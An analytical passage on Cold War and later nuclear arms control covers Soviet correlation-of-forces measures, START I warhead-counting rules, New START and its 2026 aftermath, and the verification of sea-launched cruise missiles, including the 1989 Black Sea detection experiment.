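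In these accounts, parity forced Washington to negotiate and moved the main competition from arms to economics, politics and ideology. Soviet writers cited the SALT agreements as proof of the shift. A Soviet leader could therefore sign equal ceilings on missiles without believing that the two sides were evenly matched overall or that their rivalry had ended. Brezhnev told a party congress in February 1976 that he saw détente as a way to create better conditions for building socialism and communism.

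The American standard of essential equivalence weighed each side's military advantages against the other's. The Soviet demand for "equality and equal security" also took geography into account, and the correlation of forces was broader still, including Western recessions and African revolutions.

Soviet writers give Nitze some support. They believed that growing Soviet military power made the West less likely to intervene against revolutions in poor countries. But they linked this to parity, which they thought the Soviet Union already had, and not to an ability to destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos.

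### Weighing one division against another

Military staffs needed a more exact measure. *Determining the Balance of Forces in Ground Forces Large Units* (Perventsev and Sokolov, 1976), a CIA translation of a secret 1968 Soviet article, starts with a case in which one side has twice as many tanks and mortars, while the other has three times as much heavy artillery and 2.4 times as many guided antitank missiles. A staff officer cannot tell from these ratios which side is stronger, a problem that American analysts of the nuclear balance would have recognized.

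Their method has three steps:

1. Choose one type of division as the standard, with a value of 1.
2. Use a computer model of a battle between two divisions to give every other type a coefficient, its fighting value compared with the standard.
3. Multiply the number of divisions of each type by its coefficient, add up each side, and divide one total by the other.

In one example, a Soviet force has 15 standard motorized rifle divisions, worth 1 each, and three armed with a different missile, worth 0.90 each, for a total of 17.7. The enemy has two American divisions at 1.29, three West German at 1.38, one British at 0.97 and two Belgian at 1.20, for a total of 10.09. The Soviet side leads by 2.25 to 1 in number of divisions but by only 1.75 to 1 in weighted totals.

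In another example, each side has 16 infantry divisions of this kind, and the Soviet side has reinforced five of its own with extra artillery or missiles. The Soviet side is still slightly behind in the weighted totals, with 16.38 to the enemy's 17.12.

The weights still depend on judgement, because someone has to decide what goes into the battle model. For instance, Perventsev and Sokolov left out soldiers who did not operate weapons systems, reasoning that both sides had about the same number. They also warned that staffs would have to recalculate the coefficients whenever a division's equipment changed.

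### Four ratios for nuclear forces

In *Soviet Strategic Nuclear Measures of Effectiveness*, Levy (1992) looked for similar calculations of the nuclear balance. She worked at the research institute RAND and relied on Soviet technical literature, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s. Nobody outside the Soviet General Staff knew which equations it used, so her four measures are a reconstruction.

Each one is a Soviet total divided by an American total, so a result above 1 favours the Soviet Union. For each type of weapon, let n be the number of warheads, Y the yield of each in megatons, s the chance that the weapon survives on the ground, and p the chance that it gets through the enemy's defences. The totals are:

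- Quantitative = sum of n
- Equivalent TNT = sum of n × Y^(2/3)
- Anureyev = sum of n × Y^(2/3) × s × p
- Destruction potential = sum of n × u, where u is the expected number of destructive hits by one warhead on a given target

The equivalent-TNT total is very similar to the American measure of equivalent megatonnage, except that American analysts sometimes raised yields above one megaton to the power of 1/2 instead of 2/3. General I. I. Anureyev proposed the third measure in 1967. He wrote it as the prewar ratio of the two forces, multiplied by the share of each that would survive and get through, but the prewar ratio cancels out and leaves the simpler form above.

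The table shows the first three measures for 1984, calculated from Levy's totals. For illustration, she assumed that 80 percent of weapons would survive on the side that struck first and 40 percent on the other side. The calculation leaves out p. Including it would lower the American total more than the Soviet total, because more American warheads were on bombers.

| Measure, 1984 | Soviet Union | United States | Ratio |
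|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 10,005 | 10,489 | 0.95 |
| Equivalent TNT | 7,300 | 4,000 | 1.83 |
| Anureyev, Soviet Union strikes first | 5,840 | 1,600 | 3.65 |
| Anureyev, United States strikes first | 2,920 | 3,200 | 0.91 |

The ratio between the same two forces is roughly even or almost four to one, depending on who fires first. A planner who trusted Anureyev's ratio would see a large advantage in striking first, which is the danger that the concept of strategic stability addresses.

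A group of Soviet officers soon criticized Anureyev's formula. They wrote in 1968 that its simplicity was "illusory", because the single number for survival depends on readiness, speed of command, silo strength and the quality of reconnaissance, each of which needs its own model.

The destruction-potential ratio, which Levy found in a Soviet naval journal of 1980, brings in accuracy. The chance of destroying the target is 1 − e^(−u), and with Levy's definition of u this comes to:

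u = 0.69 × (lethal radius / CEP)^2

Putting this into the formula for the chance of destruction gives exactly the kill probability that American analysts used for silos, so the result is just as sensitive to accuracy. For a warhead with a lethal radius of 300 metres, u is about 1.0 at the CEP of 250 metres that American analysts assumed for the best Soviet missiles, and 0.39 at the roughly 400 metres given in Soviet records. An American using this measure would therefore have given those missiles about 2.6 times the destruction potential that a Soviet planner would. The measure also exaggerates the value of very accurate warheads. If the CEP is half the lethal radius, u is 2.8, although one warhead cannot destroy more than one silo.

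### Which measure the General Staff used

Levy thinks the General Staff probably relied mainly on destruction potential and kept the simple warhead count because it was familiar. Her best reason for thinking they relied on destruction potential is that American silos were hard targets, and the equivalent-TNT and Anureyev measures are suited only to soft ones.

She also doubts, less convincingly, that planners who judged forces by equivalent TNT would have let the average for a Soviet ICBM warhead fall from 2.4 in 1974 to 0.82 in 1980. But such planners would have cared about the total, not the average. Using the yields in her tables, an SS-18 with one 18-megaton warhead has an equivalent TNT of 6.9, and one with ten 0.55-megaton warheads has 6.7. The average per warhead falls by 90 percent while the total hardly changes. Replacing a single-warhead SS-11 with a six-warhead SS-19 raises the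 total from 1 to 4.

Levy also compared the measures with Soviet sources, which dated parity to the early 1970s and described it as lasting through the decade. The warhead ratio does not reach parity until 1984. Equivalent TNT reaches it in 1972, but the Soviet lead then keeps growing. Anureyev's ratio reaches it in 1966 if the Soviet Union strikes first and in 1984 if the United States does. She did not calculate destruction potential, which would have required a list of targets in both countries.

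A plain count of missile launchers fits the date better than any of the three. By Levy's figures, the Soviet Union had 1,672 launchers in 1970 and the United States had 1,710. When Soviet officials spoke of parity, they may have been thinking of this launcher count, which SALT I was about to freeze, rather than a staff formula.

Soviet specialists did not claim to have a perfect measure. A 1970 textbook on missile design called a "single and universal effectiveness criterion" obviously impossible, and the Santa Fe Corporation later told the Pentagon much the same. In 1969, a Soviet colonel pointed out that the United States had far more weapons than its opponents in Vietnam and was still not winning.

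### Russian practice now

Russian planners still use the military version. *Russian Assessments and Applications of the Correlation of Forces and Means* (Reach, Kilambi and Cozad, 2020) concludes that they probably compare Russia with NATO by scoring each side's forces for "combat potential". The General Staff's research institute developed the method, which draws on expert judgement.

For these planners, the most important comparison is between NATO's ability to build up forces and strike military and economic targets from air and sea with conventional precision weapons, and Russia's ability to disrupt such an attack. Equal ceilings on nuclear missiles would do little to change the balance between these two different kinds of capability.

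Some people have also wanted to use weighted scores as a unit for negotiation. In the late 1980s a former Soviet officer, Vitaly Tsygichko, published articles recommending the Soviet military's measures for the Vienna talks on conventional forces. Levy was unsure that measures designed for planning operations would suit negotiations. The other side would have had to accept the Soviet view of what each weapon was worth.

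### Guide or justification

Deane argues that the broad concept guided Soviet decisions rather than merely excusing them afterwards. His best example is from January 1918, when the new Bolshevik government had to decide whether to accept Germany's peace terms. Lenin wanted to accept, arguing that the correlation of class forces in Russia made it impossible to keep fighting. The other leaders preferred Trotsky's plan to leave the war without signing anything. A week after Trotsky announced this, Germany attacked, and the government accepted harsh terms.

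Lenin's assessment was not a rationalization, because he made it before the decision and it was unwelcome. Trotsky had weighed the same forces and agreed that Russia could not fight, but he wrongly thought that Germany could not attack. They could use the correlation of forces to argue their positions, but not to determine who was right.

The evidence from the 1970s is less clear. Soviet military aid to poorer countries was about $6.2 billion in 1970–74, three times as much as in the previous five years. Deane sees this as a result of the new assessment, and the timing fits. But he admits it is unclear whether Soviet leaders had officially reassessed the correlation of forces at all. The aid figures would be the same if they had increased aid for other reasons and cited the correlation of forces later.

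The evidence for the military version is more direct. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former chief of the General Staff, wrote in 1990 that staffs had held exercises and calculated the future military balance before the government decided in 1988 to cut 500,000 troops. He also recalled calculations from the 1960s that showed moving resources from missiles to bombers would cost more than improving the existing force. He was writing an open letter to a magazine editor, so he may have made the planning sound more orderly than it was.

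Pipes and Zuehlke are more sceptical about the world-level judgement in *"Correlation of Forces" in Soviet Usage* (1978), the companion to Deane's study. They accept that regional assessments were useful to Soviet leaders, who could draw on specialist institutes. But they think claims about the whole world were mostly exhortation and "not a fundamental tool". They argue that a real assessment of the world balance would sometimes have required Soviet leaders to admit that it was moving against them and that they had serious problems at home. The leaders could hardly do so when the party based its right to rule on the certain victory of socialism.

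The early Bolsheviks could admit that the correlation of forces did not favour them. Lenin blamed an adverse correlation for the peace of 1918, and in 1921 he spoke of a fragile equilibrium with the capitalist countries. In Deane's examples from after 1945, the correlation always favours socialism.

Quantifying the claim did not make it more reliable. In 1975 General I. Shavrov, the head of the General Staff's academy, counted 468 wars and smaller conflicts since 1945 and scored 258 of them as successes for "progressive" forces. He presented the trend as steadily favourable, but in his own figures the success rate fell from 65 percent in 1951–55 to 49 percent in 1956–60 and did not pass 65 percent until 1971–75. He also gave each of the 394 smaller conflicts the same weight as a war.

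Despite their doubts, Pipes and Zuehlke thought the United States should take a similarly broad view. They argued that the United States was neglecting its strengths in technology, economic productivity and the appeal of democracy by concentrating on arms and diplomacy. This is a good argument for composite judgements, since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 with its nuclear forces intact, and no count of warheads would have shown the weaknesses that led to the collapse.

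A composite without agreed weights lets its makers reach the answer they want. In 1961 the Soviet party programme predicted that the country would overtake the richest capitalist states in output per head by 1970. It fell far short, yet Soviet writers chose 1969–70 as the date of the country's latest decisive gain.

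## START I: attributing warheads to missiles and bombers

A weighted total is useful in a treaty only if both sides accept the weights. President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I on 31 July 1991. The treaty used simple weights, and each missile counted as the number of warheads that the two governments attributed to its type in the treaty's data memorandum. A Minuteman III counted as three warheads and an SS-18 as ten, although SALT II had treated the two missiles alike.

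### How attribution worked

Neither government actually counted deployed warheads under START I, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) points out. The method had three steps:

1. Count the other side's silos, submarine tubes, mobile launchers and heavy bombers.
2. Assume that every launcher in service holds a missile of its type.
3. Multiply the number of each type by its attributed warheads and add up the results.

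The American government's explanation of the treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, describes the warhead as "not a physical object, but a unit of account". The treaty used the term "reentry vehicle" for the object on the missile.

The second step prevented arguments about empty launchers by counting a silo as full even after its owner had removed the missile. The United States emptied 50 MX silos by 2005 and 50 Minuteman III silos by 2008, but all 100 still counted because it had not destroyed them. A new silo began to count once builders had dug it and poured the concrete, or 12 months after they started digging, whichever came first, so a country could not keep a silo out of the total by leaving it unfinished.

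At the Washington summit of December 1987, the two governments had agreed on nearly all the numbers for existing missiles. The table compares some of these numbers with the flight-test record listed in SALT II. The American figures follow from the September 1990 totals that the Arms Control Association reproduces.

| Missile | Most re-entry vehicles tested by May 1979 | Warheads attributed in START I |
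|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 7 | 3 |
| Poseidon | 14 | 10 |
| Trident I (C-4) | 7 | 8 |
| SS-19 | 6 | 6 |
| SS-18 | 10 | 10 |
| SS-N-18 | 7 | 3 |

According to the Congressional Research Service, the number of warheads attributed to a missile usually equalled the most it had carried in tests. The Minuteman III and Poseidon were large exceptions, for which the negotiators accepted numbers close to what the United States actually deployed. The treaty banned both sides from testing or deploying any missile with more warheads than its attributed number. As long as they complied, the count could overstate but not understate what a missile carried.

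### The limits

The ceilings came down in three stages, which ended three, five and seven years after the treaty entered into force. The table compares them with the forces the two governments declared in 1990.

| | US, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 2,246 | 2,500 | 2,100 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| All attributed warheads | 10,563 | 10,271 | 9,150 | 7,950 | 6,000 |
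| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 | 8,050 | 6,750 | 4,900 |

Besides the limits on heavy missiles and throw-weight, the treaty allowed each side at most 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs, which counted toward the limit of 4,900. The two governments dealt with sea-launched cruise missiles in declarations outside the treaty.

A country that wanted to use its full limit of 6,000 attributed warheads had to put at least 1,100 of them on bombers, because missiles could account for only 4,900. The United States had 2,353 on bombers in 1990 and the Soviet Union had 855, so the Soviet Union would have needed more bombers to reach the limit.

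The cap on mobile missiles is harder to justify on grounds of stability, because mobile missiles are more likely than missiles in silos to survive an attack. But they are also hard to count, and Pifer (2010) writes in *New START* that the limit came from American concern that Moscow would build hundreds of them.

### Downloading

Downloading a missile, or declaring it with fewer warheads, could bring its warhead count closer to the number it actually carried. But a country could put the removed warheads back much faster than it could build new missiles, which made downloading the SS-18 dangerous.

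For other missiles, the negotiators allowed downloading within limits, which the State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* sets out:

- Each side could take credit for removing no more than 1,250 warheads at any one time.
- The United States could download the Minuteman III and two other types. The Soviet Union could download two types besides the SS-N-18.
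- Reductions on those two other types could not exceed 500 warheads in all, or four per missile.
- All ICBMs of one type at a base had to have the same attributed number.
- If a country removed more than two warheads from a missile, it had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a smaller one. For the Minuteman III this applied to any reduction.

Under another rule, if a country cut one of its other ICBM types to six warheads, for example, none of its new ICBMs could have more than six. This prevented it from downloading old missiles to make room for new ones with more warheads.

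The requirement to destroy platforms was the weakest safeguard, because the treaty did not define the platform and provided no way to verify its destruction. The 1987 agreement had given the SS-N-18 seven warheads, but in late 1990 the Soviet government reported that it had cut all of these missiles to three warheads each. The Americans relied on a written assurance from Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze to Secretary of State James Baker that the old seven-warhead front ends no longer existed. They accepted the lower number but counted the four warheads removed from each missile against the Soviet allowance of 1,250.

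The United States used less than half of its allowance. In State Department data for January 2009, 550 Minuteman III launchers count as 1,250 warheads, 400 fewer than if each counted as three. The 96 Trident I missiles count as six warheads each instead of eight, a reduction of 192. The Navy could remove at most two warheads from each Trident I without having to replace its platform.

### Bombers at a discount

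Under SALT II, bombers with long-range cruise missiles counted toward the ceiling of 1,320. To keep its other bombers from counting toward that ceiling, a country had to distinguish the two kinds by visible features related to what each aircraft could do.

START I kept this idea and added inspections. Bombers without cruise missiles had to be visibly different from bombers with them, either in satellite evidence or, if that was inconclusive, during an inspection. Any B-52 that could not be told apart from the cruise-missile carriers counted as one. The B-2, a new American bomber, did not count as a cruise-missile carrier unless the United States tested a long-range nuclear cruise missile from it.

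The attributed numbers were well below what the aircraft could carry:

| Bomber | Attributed warheads | Possible load |
|---|---|---|
| American, with long-range cruise missiles | 10 | up to 20 |
| Soviet, with long-range cruise missiles | 8 | up to 16 |
| Either side, without them | 1 | 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles |

The lower rate for cruise-missile carriers applied only to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet aircraft. Each additional bomber counted as one warhead for every cruise missile its variant was equipped to carry. The United States had 189 B-52 cruise-missile carriers in 1990. The first 150 counted as 1,500 warheads, and the other 39 counted as 12 each, or 468. The total matches the 1,968 listed by the Arms Control Association.

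American negotiators pressed for the discount on bomber weapons. Pifer gives their reasons: bombers are slower than missiles, can be recalled, and have to get past air defences that no treaty limited. A government that wanted to discourage first strikes therefore had reason to count fewer weapons against the ceiling than its bombers could carry.

The discount also suited the United States, which had more than three times as many heavy bombers as the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators objected that it undercounted cruise missiles, so the two sides compromised on the rule for aircraft beyond the first 150. With full loads, the discount left nearly equal numbers of cruise missiles uncounted, up to 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet. The treaty set no similar threshold for bombers carrying bombs and short-range missiles.

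### One force, three totals

*Reductions in the US Strategic Nuclear Arsenal* (Mehuron, 1992) describes a force that the United States might have had in 1998 under START I. The table shows the number of weapons this force could carry, its count under the START I rules, and its count under the 2010 New START treaty, which counted the warheads actually on missiles and one for each bomber.

| | Number | Actual load | START I | New START |
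|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-52H, with cruise missiles | 93 | 1,860 | 930 | 93 |
| B-1B | 95 | 1,520 | 95 | 95 |
| B-2 | 20 | 320 | 20 | 20 |
| Minuteman III | 500 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| MX | 50 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Trident missiles on 18 submarines | 432 | 3,456 | 3,456 | 3,456 |
| Total | 1,190 | 8,556 | 5,901 | 5,064 |

The force is 99 warheads under the START I limit, but it has 8,556 weapons. Bombers carry 43 percent of those weapons but account for 18 percent of the START I total and 4 percent of the New START total. The missile figures are the same in all three columns because Mehuron assumed that each missile carried its full attributed number of warheads.

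Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* (1996) estimated that the 6,000 ceiling could allow the United States up to 9,000 real weapons. For example, suppose a country has 4,400 warheads on missiles, 150 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each, and 100 bombers with 16 bombs each. Its treaty total is 4,400 + 1,500 + 100 = 6,000, but its real total is 4,400 + 3,000 + 1,600 = 9,000.

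The figure could be higher with more bombers of the second kind. In September 1991 the Congressional Budget Office told the Senate that the United States could keep over 10,000 strategic warheads, assuming it bought 75 B-2s. By that estimate, the American arsenal would shrink by 19 percent, from 12,900 warheads to about 10,500, while the treaty count would fall by 43 percent. The Budget Office also found that existing plans included most of the cut.

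By 2009 the counting rules were overcounting deployed warheads instead of undercounting them. The United States had removed many more warheads from its missiles than the START I count reflected, and most of its Trident IIs carried fewer than the eight warheads that the treaty attributed to each. Pifer reports that in July 2009 the United States had more than 5,900 warheads under the treaty's rules but deployed about 2,200. Russia had almost 3,900 under the same rules, and most analysts thought it deployed 2,600 to 2,700.

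### Checking the numbers

Under START I, inspectors could look at a missile's front end to confirm that it carried no more re-entry vehicles than its attributed number, without having to find out how many the whole force carried. The two governments exchanged data every six months and exhibited each type of weapon to confirm its technical characteristics. American monitors were stationed permanently outside the Votkinsk factory in Russia, where counting mobile ICBMs as they came out was much easier than looking for them in the forest.

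Inspectors had more to check under New START, because missiles of the same type could now carry different numbers of warheads. Each side declared its total number of deployed warheads, and the other could make ten base visits a year. At each visit, the hosts gave the inspectors a list of how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile at random and checked it against the list.

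Even so few checks would probably detect large-scale cheating. If a country overloaded one missile in ten at every base, ten random checks a year would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one in the first year and would almost certainly find one within five. If it overloaded one in a hundred, the chance would be 10 percent in the first year and 39 percent over five. The larger violation matters much more militarily, so this is a reasonable result for so few checks.

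### New START

The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which preceded New START, had almost no counting rules. It limited each country to 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but let each define that term for itself. The United States counted bomber weapons stored at bomber bases and Russia did not, so equal totals would have covered different sets of weapons.

New START restored common definitions, but counting the weapons actually loaded on bombers would have given zero, because neither country routinely kept nuclear weapons on its aircraft. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) reports that the United States wanted to count and verify the weapons at bomber bases and that Russia refused. The two countries settled on an arbitrary count of one weapon per bomber, which is too high if "deployed" means on the aircraft and too low if it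 includes weapons stored nearby.

New START also dropped START I's limits on particular kinds of missile. *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* lists 1,737 American warheads on 812 deployed delivery vehicles in March 2012, and 1,492 Russian warheads on 494. The American count had fallen by about 4,200 since July 2009, but roughly 3,700 of that was the gap that already existed in 2009 between the warheads attributed under START I and those actually deployed.

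The new rule gave full credit for downloading and put no cap on it, which revived the fear that removed warheads would be put back on missiles. Pifer estimated that the United States could raise its deployed total from 1,550 to perhaps more than 3,000 within months, and presented this as insurance against Russian cheating. The same capacity looks like a threat to Moscow, which had proposed a limit of 500 launchers in 2009 that would have left less room for extra warheads. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the end of the treaty on Washington's readiness to use its "breakaway" nuclear capability. He apparently meant putting warheads back on American missiles.

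The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reports that on the day New START expired, President Trump wrote that experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending it. Russia's offer to keep observing the limits for a year did not include verification. The analyst Sokov, quoted in Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, thought such an arrangement would be largely symbolic without inspections, though it might make the next few years slightly more predictable.

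### Ceilings for three countries

Liang reports that Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, objected to simply renewing New START's limits because the treaty did not cover Russia's larger stock of tactical nuclear weapons. The administration also wanted a treaty that included China. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that no negotiations were under way by December and called for a freeze on the nuclear forces of all three countries, Britain and France.

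Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposes that each of the three pledge to deploy no more than 700 delivery vehicles, the New START limit. His figures show why he prefers counting delivery vehicles to counting warheads.

| | Deployed delivery vehicles | Warheads in the stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 659 (2022) | 3,748 (2023) |
| Russia | 540 (2022) | about 4,600 |
| China | about 492 (2025) | more than 600 |

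The pledge would not require any of the three countries to cut anything, and satellites could check the total. A limit on warheads would require inspections beyond any that China has accepted. But the pledge would not stop any of the three from putting more warheads on its missiles, a gap that SALT I also left in 1972.

China's count also depends on how to treat the roughly 150 launchers that Lewis considers empty. New START counted an empty launcher as non-deployed, which gives 492. START I would have counted it as holding a missile, which gives 642. Both totals are under the limit of 700, but the START I rule would leave China room for only 58 more.

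Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* argues that equal ceilings are unlikely to work among three rivals. According to the essay, Washington could not accept limits that let Russia and China each match it, because the two are aligned, and Moscow and Beijing would not accept a combined total below the American one. The essay recommends exchanging data, declaring plans and setting political benchmarks that discourage large increases, rather than imposing binding limits.

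This is a serious objection to a permanent treaty based on parity, but a weaker one to a temporary pledge like Lewis's, which is close to a political benchmark. A ceiling of 700 each would let Russia and China have 1,400 delivery vehicles between them, twice the American limit. However, by Lewis's figures they already have 1,032 to the United States' 659, and since February no agreement has limited how far that ratio can grow.

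## Sea-launched cruise missiles: limits declared outside the treaty

The counting rules of START I were based on silos, submarines and bombers, which satellites could find. Sea-launched cruise missiles had no comparable feature for satellites to find, and the United States refused to limit them in the treaty. The two governments instead declared limits on them in public statements on the day they signed START I.

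### A missile that fits a torpedo tube

The American version, the Tomahawk, was 20 feet 3 inches long and 21 inches across, so a submarine could fire it from an ordinary torpedo tube. It looked about as big as a seagull on radar. According to Huisken's *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (1980), it flew below 200 feet at about 530 miles an hour, carried a 200-kiloton warhead and had covered more than 2,000 miles in tests.

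The earlier counting rules did not work for sea-launched cruise missiles. Almost any ship could carry them, so counting launchers would have included torpedo tubes and launch cells that held something else. A type rule depends on flight tests, which did not reliably show a missile's maximum range or kind of warhead. The Pentagon wanted a nuclear version for attacking targets on land, while the Navy wanted to put a conventional anti-ship version on many ships and submarines. The two versions might look identical from outside. Counting every missile as the most capable version of its type would have counted all the conventional ones as nuclear.

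Air-launched cruise missiles were easier to handle, because negotiators could count the bombers that carried them.

In the early 1970s some American officials argued that verification problems would probably keep cruise missiles out of SALT for good. Since the Soviet Union already had naval cruise missiles, they thought the United States should have its own. They also wanted something to bargain with, because Soviet negotiators had apparently refused early in SALT I to discuss these weapons. Around the end of 1974, when the Soviet Union became anxious to limit the new American missiles, the United States had still not decided what to use them for. Enthusiasm for them in the United States and NATO grew only afterwards, leaving American negotiators less and less room to trade them away.

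### The 600-kilometre line

In 1975 Soviet negotiators wanted a range threshold of 600 kilometres, while the Americans suggested one between about 1,500 and 2,000. The lower figure suited the Soviet navy, which had many types of nuclear cruise missile with ranges under 600 kilometres. Nazarkin recalls that Soviet interceptors could reach no further than 600 kilometres, which was a defensive reason for the figure, at least for air-launched missiles.

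In January 1976 Kissinger offered to put longer-range missiles on only 25 surface ships. He reportedly wanted ten launchers on each, or 250 in all. The Soviet side refused, and in March it proposed counting every longer-range missile at sea against the Vladivostok ceilings, so that one Tomahawk would have counted the same as one ICBM.

Carter and Brezhnev postponed the problem. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States and the Soviet Union* (1979), signed with SALT II, barred both sides from deploying cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres at sea or on land. The protocol was due to expire at the end of 1981, and until then both sides could keep testing single-warhead missiles at any range. The Soviet Union had wanted the limit to last as long as the treaty, through 1985, and American critics feared that it would win this in talks on an extension.

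The protocol solved the problem of look-alike warheads. In late 1978 Gromyko insisted that the limits apply to all cruise missiles, whatever they carried, and Huisken reports that the United States agreed. Inspectors would not have needed to know what was inside. But the Navy's conventional anti-ship missile was to have a range of 400 nautical miles (about 740 kilometres), so the protocol would have stopped its deployment as well. This was tolerable for two and a half years while the missiles were still in development, but would have been much harder to accept once they were on ships. The protocol could take effect only with the treaty, which never entered into force.

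### The argument in START

By the late 1980s the United States was ahead in deploying both nuclear and conventional sea-launched cruise missiles. The Soviet government argued that an agreement on other strategic weapons could become meaningless if these missiles multiplied (Fetter and von Hippel 1990, *Measurements of Radiation from a Soviet Warhead*). It thought limits could be verified and offered to test verification methods jointly.

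The American government replied that sea-launched cruise missiles were not strategic weapons and that nobody could verify a limit on them, since a country could make, store and deploy them without drawing attention. The Navy also refused to let Soviet inspectors aboard its ships. Its policy was to neither confirm nor deny whether any particular ship carried nuclear weapons, because such weapons were a politically sensitive issue in many foreign ports.

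Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, complains in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start* (1989) that the United States agreed to joint experiments at the Washington summit of December 1987 but did nothing about them for the next two years. A Soviet account translated in JPRS's *Science & Technology* (1991) lists the American reasons for turning down the official Soviet offer: a crew could shield a warhead or hide it below deck, a navy could keep its warheads ashore until a crisis, and measurements might reveal how American warheads were built. The objection about warheads kept ashore was the hardest to answer, because no detector on a ship can find a warhead in a depot.

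### The Black Sea experiment

Cochran's group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences arranged a test without the American government, which opposed it. On 5 July 1989 their scientists boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, at anchor off Yalta. The Soviet Navy had emptied all but one of the ship's 16 launchers and told the scientists which one held the nuclear missile. Cochran reports in *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011) hearing that Gorbachev had ordered the navy to provide the warhead over the strenuous objections of Yuli Khariton, who directed a Soviet weapons laboratory.

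The method works because nuclear warheads are slightly radioactive. Each radioactive isotope, or variety of an element, gives off gamma rays at its own set of energies. A germanium detector can measure those energies precisely enough to identify uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the materials that make a nuclear explosion possible. Plutonium in weapons also gives off neutrons, which other instruments can detect from further away. The two teams brought seven instruments.

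| Instrument | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American germanium detector | On the launcher, about 0.7 m from the warhead | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
| Soviet germanium detector and two portable sodium iodide detectors | Aboard the *Slava* | Measured energies less precisely and added little |
| Large sodium iodide detector | On a ship passing alongside | Missed the warhead |
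| Gamma-ray telescope on a truck | On shore | Missed the warhead |
| Neutron detectors on helicopters | About 30 m and 76 m away | Found a source in the right part of the ship |

The Soviet hosts allowed the Americans ten minutes of measurement, and a KGB officer stood over them to enforce the limit. The Americans collected 24 minutes of data by adding periods of "setup" and "calibration". Their detector registered 393 gamma rays a second above the warhead, 36 on the empty launcher next to it and 11 on the open deck.

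From these readings, Fetter, Cochran and colleagues calculated in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (1990) that a ten-minute measurement could have identified the warhead from about 4 metres above it. Through the side of the launcher, the distance fell to 3 metres for plutonium and 1.5 metres for uranium. Looking for extra radiation would have worked no better, because natural radiation seemed to vary by a factor of two over 30 metres of the ship, so a small excess might have come from the steel. An inspector with such an instrument would have to go aboard, which the US Navy refused to allow.

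The helicopters flew slowly past the ship and recorded neutrons from ten zones along it, so they did not need permission to board. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990) reports that at 30 metres the zone with the missile gave 6.9 counts a second above background, when 2.5 were enough for a detection. At 76 metres it gave 2.9 against a threshold of 2.7, so the method was close to its limit. On the nearer pass, a zone with no warhead also exceeded the threshold by 0.01 counts a second, and the scientists marked it "maybe".

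Belyaev and colleagues also disclosed that the Soviet Union had tried the system on NATO ships in 1978 and 1979 and detected nuclear weapons on some American ships in the Mediterranean. If that is right, the Navy's silence hid its warheads more from the public in foreign ports than from the Soviet Union.

The test was easy because the scientists were looking for a single warhead in a known location, in an unshielded launcher above the deck. It did not show how an inspector would find a warhead in a submarine. The 12-centimetre gap between the missile and its tube could have held enough tungsten to block the gamma rays, although an inspector could have found the tungsten by looking inside. When the two teams met in Washington in December 1989, they agreed that warheads behind shielding or near a ship's reactor would be extremely hard to detect, but they still declared that acceptable monitoring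 was "entirely possible".

Cochran wanted to combine radiation detectors at the gates of shore bases, tags and seals on missile canisters and launchers, and surprise inspections at sea. He cited George Lewis, of a Stanford team studying the problem, who had noted that a crew apparently could not move a complete cruise missile below deck on a surface warship without cutting through the deck. Cochran wanted these measures to enforce a ban on nuclear missiles aboard surface ships, because finding even one would then prove a violation. The plan was reasonable for surface ships but did not cover submarines.

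The American worry about warhead secrets had some basis. Fetter and colleagues thought their measurements revealed nothing sensitive, but Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. Cochran heard that scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory had worked out the warhead's general type by comparing the readings with a library of American designs. A detector that recorded only a few chosen energies would have revealed less.

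### The declarations of 1991

In September 1989, two months after the experiment, the two governments agreed to set the dispute aside and go on with the rest of START. Moscow would accept a limit outside the treaty but wanted it to be legally binding. Nazarkin informally discussed possible compromises with his American counterpart, Richard Burt. *The New York Times* learned of their "thinking aloud", and Nazarkin was reprimanded for exceeding his instructions. The final arrangement was similar to the compromises they had discussed.

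On 31 July 1991 the two governments exchanged identically worded declarations. The American government's analysis, published by the Federation of American Scientists, sets out the terms:

- Every year, each side would announce the largest number of nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres that it planned to deploy in each of the next five years.
- It could revise these plans annually, but the number deployed could never exceed 880.
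- Only missiles aboard ships and submarines counted. Each side could own as many as it liked.
- Conventional missiles were free of any limit.
- Each side would confidentially report its deployed nuclear missiles with ranges of 300 to 600 kilometres, which did not count towards the 880.
- Neither side would build a sea-launched cruise missile with more than one nuclear warhead. Neither had any.

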